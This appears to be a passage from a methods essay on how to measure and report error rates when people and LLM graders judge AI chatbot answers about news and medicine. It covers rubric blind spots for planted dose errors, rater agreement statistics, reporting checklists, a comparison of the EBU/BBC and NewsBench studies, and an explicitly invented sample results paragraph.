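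Repeating the grading doesn't remove a consistent bias either. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write 135 research papers, then used GPT-6-Astra to grade each paper four times against a rubric and averaged the results. An agent running on GPT-6-Astra also wrote 15 of the papers, and 11 of those passed the integrity check, more than any other agent's. Its papers may have been the most honest, or the grader may have been biased towards papers written by its own model. Such a bias would probably affect all four runs, so only an outside comparison can settle the question.

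*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that two models whose scores correlated equally well with human essay scores differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays. Correlation doesn't reveal a difference in severity, because a grader that takes 200 points off every essay still ranks them in the same order. Moving to a newer version of a model also shifted scores by up to 13% of the scale.

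The paper recommends using a set of anchor items, as human teams do. Correcting the model's scores against human scores on 30 to 100 essays removed most of the error that such a correction can remove. Regrading a fixed set of 20 essays caught four of the five shifts between model versions. A year-long news study should do the same, because the company hosting the grader may change or withdraw the model.

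### Known errors in medical answers

A grader can apply every criterion in a rubric correctly and still give a dangerous answer a high score if no criterion covers the error. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, tested this by planting errors in medical answers. In one example, an answer with a safe instruction and a version with a hundredfold dose error received indistinguishable scores.

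OpenAI's model o3 wrote the original answers, which responded to questions from HealthBench and two other medical benchmarks. For each answer, two models chose from 13 types of error, such as a wrong dose, a wrong diagnosis or an invented study. Another model then inserted a single error. A program checked that the rest of the answer was unchanged, and a further model checked that the error was present and could plausibly affect the patient's care.

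An automated grader scored both versions with the benchmark's own rubric. Ties were the most common result on all three benchmarks. On HealthBench, where the rubrics did best, the original won only about 20 percentage points more often than it lost. It won most comparisons for only three of the 13 types of error. Using other models as graders didn't change the main result.

The rubrics miss these errors because the people writing the criteria don't know what a future answer will get wrong. A physician can include a criterion that an answer about chest pain should send the patient to hospital, but she can't list every wrong dose of every drug that a chatbot might mention. The rubrics therefore often covered under-triage, such as telling someone with chest pain to wait, but usually didn't cover wrong doses or wrong cut-off values.

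In a separate experiment, Farrow and colleagues found that rubrics were much worse at distinguishing correct medical answers from false ones without criteria that name specific facts. They used 195 pairs of correct and false answers and detailed rubrics with about 29 criteria per question. With the full rubrics, the correct answer won 77% of the comparisons and 4% were ties. Without the fact-checking criteria, it won only 47%, and 39% were ties. These results probably overstate how well the rubrics work, because the model that wrote the rubrics had seen the research summaries from which the correct answers came.

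A rubric score measures how well an answer does on the points its writers thought of, so an answer can score well and still contain a serious error. Adding criteria helps only if they cover the fact that is wrong. If no criterion covers a drug's dose, for example, perfect agreement among graders would not reveal that the dose is wrong.

### Did the planted errors matter?

To check whether the planted errors were trivial, five doctors, four medical students, two physiotherapists and a pharmacist reviewed 117 of the HealthBench pairs. Each pair went to two reviewers, who independently judged whether the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. They judged that it could in 80.3% of the 234 reviews.

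The two reviewers agreed on 69.2% of the pairs, which is weak agreement, because two reviewers who each said yes to a random 80% of the pairs would agree on about 68%. The counts are more reassuring, since both reviewers said yes for 76 of the 117 pairs and both said no for only five.

Most of the disagreement came from four types of error: invented evidence, overconfidence, unsupported extra diagnoses, and sending patients to emergency care unnecessarily. In one pair, the planted error was an invented study supporting a correct statistic about hair transplants. A physiotherapist thought it wouldn't change the patient's treatment, while a doctor thought it might make the patient more likely to consent. They agreed the study was fake, so this was another disagreement about severity rather than facts.

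Without those four types, agreement rises to 84%. Every reviewer who saw a wrong dose or a wrong cut-off value said it could change the patient's care, although there were only nine pairs of each type. The rubrics did especially badly on these two types, so errors that clinicians consider debatable can't explain the ties.

### Two partial remedies

Farrow and colleagues first tried adding the types of error to the rubric as criteria. On a sample of HealthBench answers, this caught 90.6% of the invented evidence, 86.4% of the unnecessary emergency referrals and 61.8% of the wrong treatments. But the grader also flagged many real studies as invented, particularly those published after its training data ended. The criteria also specified exactly which kind of error to look for, which organisers who grade ordinary answers won't know in advance.

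The second remedy was a simplified version of SAFE, a method that checks claims using web searches. Farrow and colleagues tried it on 380 pairs that the rubrics had scored as ties. It selected the planted error for checking in 88.7% of the pairs and judged the error unsupported in 87.5% of those, so it caught about 78% of the errors overall. It did well on wrong doses, which are hard to cover in a rubric.

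But it also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers. Some of these flags may be right, since nobody had checked the originals for errors. If most are wrong, a study that failed every flagged answer would report a high error rate even for a good chatbot. The method is more useful for choosing which answers a physician should read, as long as the physician also reads a random sample of the rest.

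### Planting errors to test human raters

Farrow and colleagues highlighted the changed passage, so the clinicians' review doesn't show whether the clinicians would have noticed the errors themselves. Without the highlighting, the same material would test how well human raters detect errors. FBI, an earlier test of automated graders, planted flaws in good answers this way, and the graders missed the drop in quality more than half the time. Busy journalists or physicians might not do much better.

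Planted errors avoid the main weakness of expert labels as a standard, which is that experts can miss errors. If the organisers take a correct answer about the Lindhaven bridge and replace "the regional transport authority" with "the city council", they know that the new version contains an error. The people who write the codebook still have to decide in advance whether that error is significant.

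Suppose the organisers carefully check 60 answers and make a second version of each with one significant error. They mix both versions in with the ordinary answers, but no rater sees both versions of the same answer. Raters flag 45 of the 60 altered answers and six of the 60 originals, so their sensitivity is 75% and their specificity is 90%. The difference between the two flag rates is 65 points, with a margin of error of about 13 points. This difference equals sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is the divisor in the correction formula.

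A flag on an altered answer should count as a success only if the rater identifies the planted error. Otherwise a rater who objects to the answer's tone gets credit for finding a wrong date. When a rater flags an unaltered answer, the organisers should check the flag before treating it as a false alarm, because the rater may have found an error the organisers missed.

The estimate also depends on how closely the planted errors resemble natural ones. A model that inserts errors may leave clumsy phrases that make them easy to spot, while natural errors often appear in fluent text and may come from a misleading source that the rater will also find. The organisers can collect real errors from earlier studies, such as the EBU's toolkit, and plant similar ones in roughly their natural proportions. They should also report sensitivity for each type of error, since a team may find nearly every altered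 quote but miss most omissions.

Raters who know they are being tested may read more carefully than usual, which would make the estimate too high. It is fair to tell them at the start that some answers contain planted errors, but spreading those answers thinly over the whole grading period should limit the effect. Spreading them out also shows whether raters miss more errors late in the day. The organisers must leave the planted answers out of the published error rate.

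The organisers can give the automated grader the same answers and compare it with the raters without treating the raters' labels as correct. For example, the raters might find 75% of the planted errors and the automated grader 60%. If the two miss different errors, using both will catch more than either alone.

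## What a study should report

Readers can judge a published error rate only if the organisers explain how they produced it. Several disciplines have reporting standards for work like this, but none was written for a study in which newsrooms in different countries grade AI answers.

### What the existing standards ask for

Lombard, Snyder-Duch and Bracken (2002), in *Content Analysis in Mass Communication*, examined 200 studies from the 1990s. About 69% reported a reliability test, but only 41% gave a result for each variable. After finding these gaps, Lombard and colleagues wrote guidelines that ask researchers to report how many units they coded twice and how they chose them, who the coders were, how long training took, which coefficient they used, how they settled disagreements, and where readers can get the codebook. They recommend coding at least 50 units or a tenth of the material twice.

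They also said that percent agreement is not enough on its own, but accepted several other coefficients. In *Reliability in Content Analysis* (2004), Krippendorff argued that their discussion showed how widely people misunderstand these measures, and he recommended alpha. Lombard and colleagues replied in *A Call for Standardization in Content Analysis Reliability*, restating their aim that every research report clearly explain how its authors tested reliability and what they found. In 2015, Stephen Lacy and colleagues recommended reporting percent agreement with a chance-corrected coefficient, and adding AC1 when agreement is high but alpha is low.

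Jan Kottner and colleagues published the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS) for medical researchers in 2011. The 15 items include the rater population, the reasons for the sample size, whether raters worked independently, and the statistical uncertainty of the results. The last item is to provide detailed results, for example in an online supplement.

In language technology, Anastasia Shimorina and Anya Belz designed the Human Evaluation Datasheet, a long questionnaire for researchers who have people judge a system's output. Researchers have to state whether they paid the raters, whether they already knew them, and whether any of the study's authors served as raters. The field needs such questions, judging by a review of 591 language datasets that James cites. The review found that quality control was inconsistent and that many papers reported kappa without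 considering how rare some categories were or how expert the annotators were.

Two checklists from 2025 list what studies of medical AI should report. TRIPOD-LLM, for studies of language models in health care, includes how many people labelled the data, what share of the data more than one person labelled, and how well they agreed. CHART, for studies of chatbots that give health advice, includes the model version, the prompts and how researchers evaluated the answers.

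These standards all cover reporting, so a study can meet them and still use a bad method. In *The Alberta Quality Assessment Tool*, Ye, Mitchell and colleagues therefore offer a way to judge how likely a study's method is to bias its results when people evaluate AI answers to medical questions. Users rate nine possible sources of bias as "low", "high" or "unclear", including how the researchers chose the questions, the reference answers, the AI answers and the evaluators. If the researchers hid the source of each answer, users also assess whether this worked.

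Ye and colleagues tested the tool on 16 studies. Two physicians rated each study without training, which is a fairly strict test of the written instructions. They agreed on 86.1% of the ratings (kappa 0.70). Agreement was highest on how researchers had selected the questions (kappa 0.86) and lowest on how they had selected the AI answers (kappa 0.30), though 16 studies are too few to measure agreement on any single item well.

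The overall figures also improved after the test. The physicians originally rated 12 items, with 82.8% agreement and a kappa of 0.63. During peer review, the panel moved reporting and conflicts of interest out of the rated part because it judged that neither is itself a mechanism of bias. Ye and colleagues then recalculated agreement for the remaining nine items, and kappa rose to 0.70. The percentages imply that the physicians had agreed on only 35 of the 48 ratings removed. The panel may have been right to move those items, but the increase came from removing them, not from clearer instructions.

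### Where the standards conflict or fall short

The dispute over coefficients matters less for reporting than for interpretation. If two raters give yes-or-no grades, a table of four counts lets readers calculate percent agreement, kappa, alpha or AC1, so the organisers can choose just one coefficient for the text.

Following the advice to grade a fixed percentage of answers twice does not always give a precise kappa. In the broadcasters' study, a tenth of the answers would be about 270. That is plenty if half the answers contain a significant error, but far too few if only a tenth do. A fixed percentage is a reasonable minimum, provided the organisers also publish the confidence interval for kappa.

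Surprisingly, the Alberta tool has no item on agreement between evaluators. A study in which one physician graded every answer could be rated "low risk" on all nine items, even if a second physician would have failed twice as many answers. The tool should be used with GRRAS or TRIPOD-LLM, which include items on agreement.

None of these standards has a separate item for agreement between institutions or between languages. Researchers could follow all of them, report a high alpha within each newsroom, and never discover that one newsroom was twice as strict as another. Ye and colleagues developed their tool in English and tested it only on English-language studies. They suggest that multilingual studies may need extra items, such as whether translated questions resemble those that native speakers ask.

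### A minimum list

The following list combines the most useful items from these standards with what studies by several teams need.

1. The full codebook, with graded examples, a version number and any translations. Other raters can't repeat the grading without it, and the version number shows whether the rules changed partway through.
2. Who the raters were, how the organisers chose them, who paid them, and what interest they or their employers have in the result. A reader can then consider whether other raters would have been more lenient.
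3. What the organisers hid from the raters, and whether the raters could guess it anyway.
4. The unit, the number by which the organisers divided the failures, and the rule for combining several grades or criteria into one verdict. Each can change the rate without any change in the answers.
5. The share of answers that two raters graded independently, and how the organisers picked them. A random sample represents the rest of the answers, whereas a selection of interesting cases doesn't.
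6. Agreement on each category before any discussion, with a coefficient, its interval and the raw counts. An average over all categories can hide the one on which raters disagree most.
7. Agreement within teams and between teams, measured on the same answers. If the organisers have no answers in common, they should state that differences between teams may reflect strictness.
8. How the organisers settled disagreements, and how many grades they changed in each direction. The procedure can raise or lower the published rate.
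9. The rate at each severity line, along with the number of "don't know" grades. Readers who would draw the line elsewhere can then see how much it matters.
10. A margin of error that allows for the choice of teams, raters and questions as well as the number of answers.
11. The individual grades, with a code in place of each rater's name. These let other researchers check the previous five entries and ask questions the organisers didn't think of.

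Forum AI's announcement of NewsBench shows why agreement should be reported separately for each category, as the sixth entry recommends. The company said it had adjusted its automated graders until they reached 86% agreement with its experts, and that about 30% of the chatbots' answers contained a factual error. In the technical paper by Wilde and colleagues, 86% is the result for political neutrality. The 30% figure depends on judging whether claims are true, and there the grader matched the experts' labels only 74% of the time. About 80% of the claims in that test were true, so a grader that marked every claim "true" would have matched the experts more often but found no errors.

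### Applying the list

The table applies the list to two studies that published error rates for AI answers about the news. "Not found" means the published report or paper doesn't contain the information, though the organisers may have it.

| Entry | EBU and BBC | NewsBench |
|---|---|---|
| Codebook | Partly: the accuracy scale, but not the briefing materials with examples | Partly: main rules described, but the neutrality flowcharts are proprietary |
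| Raters and their interests | Partly: 271 journalists and their employers, but not their experience | Partly: types of expert, but not their number or pay |
| What raters couldn't see | Reported: assistants' names, with no test of whether journalists guessed them | Not found |
| Unit and combining rule | Reported | Reported |
| Share graded twice | Not found | Reported for the test sets: at least two experts per item |
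| Agreement per category | Not found | Partly: alpha with intervals, but no raw counts |
| Agreement between teams | Not found: only the lowest and highest team rates | Not found |
| Adjudication | Partly: checks described, but not how many grades changed | Partly: a senior expert decided, but no count of changes |
| Rate at each severity line | Reported for each assistant | Not found: doubtful claims count as true |
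| Margin of error allowing for teams or raters | Not found | Not found |
| Individual grades | Not found | Not found |

The EBU published every assistant's count for each grade, including "don't know". Journalists chose that option for accuracy on only 41 of 2,709 answers, so even if all 41 contained a significant inaccuracy, the share of answers with one would rise only from 17% to about 19%. NewsBench has no equivalent figure for doubtful claims, but its intervals show much more clearly how far experts agree. For the truth of claims, the interval for alpha runs from 0.26 to 0.51. The EBU study reports nothing comparable for any criterion.

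NewsBench comes from a single organisation, but the question about teams still applies to it. Wilde and colleagues assembled panels of experts with different professional and intellectual outlooks so that nobody could dismiss the results as one faction's view. Whether that worked depends on how well experts with different outlooks agreed with one another, which a single alpha for the whole panel can't show.

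There is a case for keeping a benchmark's test questions secret, because AI companies can train their models on public ones. Publishing the grading rules is much less of a problem, since a company that trained its model to follow good rules for neutrality would presumably make it more neutral. While the grading flowcharts stay private, other experts can't check whether they would reach the same verdicts.

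The broadcasters could still fill most of the gaps in their column, because the teams saved the text of every answer and the addresses of its sources. If a second journalist regraded ten randomly chosen answers from each of the 23 sets, judging them by the facts as they stood on the original date, the organisers would have 230 pairs of grades. Some of the source pages will have changed since 2025, which would add disagreement. Publishing the existing grades would take less work and let outsiders look for signs that some teams were stricter than others.

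HealthBench shows how useful the last entry can be. OpenAI released physicians' individual grades with a code for each physician, so Borgohain and Mariathas could study the physicians' disagreements without collecting new data. The release would have been even more useful if it had included each physician's specialty and some repeat grades.

In *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, the charity Full Fact promised to make its benchmark auditable and to publish the results in full. Its first report identifies the raters as Full Fact staff, defines the five criteria and provides the benchmark answers. To audit the grading, outsiders would also need the individual grades, a sample that two staff members graded separately, and an explanation of how staff chose which answers to grade. Asking 22 questions every day for ten weeks produces about 1,500 answers from each chatbot, and grading only the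 most striking ones would make any chatbot look worse than it is.

### A version for small organisations

Grading answers is expensive, and the EBU describes its method as too dependent on journalists' time to repeat regularly at scale. A small newsroom or charity that can barely afford to grade its answers once can still do much of what the list requires by grading fewer answers, without spending more.

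Suppose a charity can pay for 75 hours of grading, and each answer takes half an hour. It could grade 150 answers once. If 30% of them contain a significant error, the margin of error is about 7 points. Or it could grade 100 answers and have a second person independently grade a random 50 of them. The margin grows to 9 points, but the charity can also estimate how often its staff disagree. If they disagree on ten of the 50, the true rate of disagreement is probably between 11% and 33%. That estimate is imprecise, but it is enough to tell whether the codebook mostly works.

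The rest of the reduced version takes about 15 hours. Writing a two-page codebook with eight graded examples might take six hours. Two people would spend a combined five hours discussing ten disagreements for 15 minutes each. Tidying the spreadsheet for publication and writing up the method would take another four hours. The charity can leave out agreement between teams, because it has only one, and can publish the four raw counts without calculating a coefficient. It should keep everything else on the list, most of which takes a sentence or two to report.

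With 90 hours of work, the charity can publish an approximate error rate for these questions, judged by its own written standard. If the same people graded four assistants on 25 questions each, it can also report differences between them of roughly 25 points or more. It can't rank assistants whose error rates are closer than that, or claim that its rate is higher than another organisation's because the chatbots got worse. To claim improvement since last year, it would need to mix some of last year's answers into the new batch and grade them again.

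An organisation with only a few days to spare could publish a list of errors instead of a percentage, with the question, date and evidence for each. Two people should confirm each error before it is listed. The list may be enough to warn readers that chatbots make these mistakes, but it would not show how often they make them.

### A model paragraph

This is how an invented study by six newsrooms could report its main result:

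> Thirty-six staff journalists at six newsrooms graded 720 answers that four AI assistants gave to 30 news questions between 1 and 12 September 2026. The newsrooms paid for the study, and two of them are suing one of the AI companies. The organisers hid the assistants' names, but journalists guessed them correctly 41% of the time, against 25% by chance. Journalists gave each whole answer one accuracy grade, using version 1.3 of the codebook, which is available in all four working languages with 24 graded examples. By the first journalist's grade, 158 answers (22%) contained a significant inaccuracy and 331 (46%) contained an inaccuracy of any kind. Newsrooms' rates of significant inaccuracy ranged from 14% to 31%. Treating the newsrooms as a sample gives a 95% interval of 16% to 28% for the overall rate. A second journalist independently graded 20 randomly chosen answers from each newsroom.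 Both journalists found a significant inaccuracy in 18 of these 120 answers, only the first in eight, only the second in six, and neither in 88. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.65 (95% interval 0.48 to 0.82) for significant inaccuracies and 0.60 (0.46 to 0.74) for inaccuracies of any kind. After discussion, the pairs classed nine of the 14 disputed answers as significant, but the published rates use the original grades. Two journalists at each newsroom also graded the same 60 answers in translation. Alpha for significant inaccuracies was 0.66 within newsrooms and 0.49 between them, so the study does not rank newsrooms or languages. The organisers have published all individual grades, with a code for each journalist.

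The paragraph is long for a news story but would fit in a sidebar. An accurate headline would be "Six newsrooms find serious errors in about one in five AI answers".

Reporting the newsrooms' rates noticeably changes the margin of error. If the organisers had treated the 720 answers as independent, their interval would have been 19% to 25%, about half as wide.

Readers can also use the raw counts to test the severity line. The rate in the double-graded sample would have been 15% if only answers that both journalists flagged had counted, and 27% if one flag had been enough.
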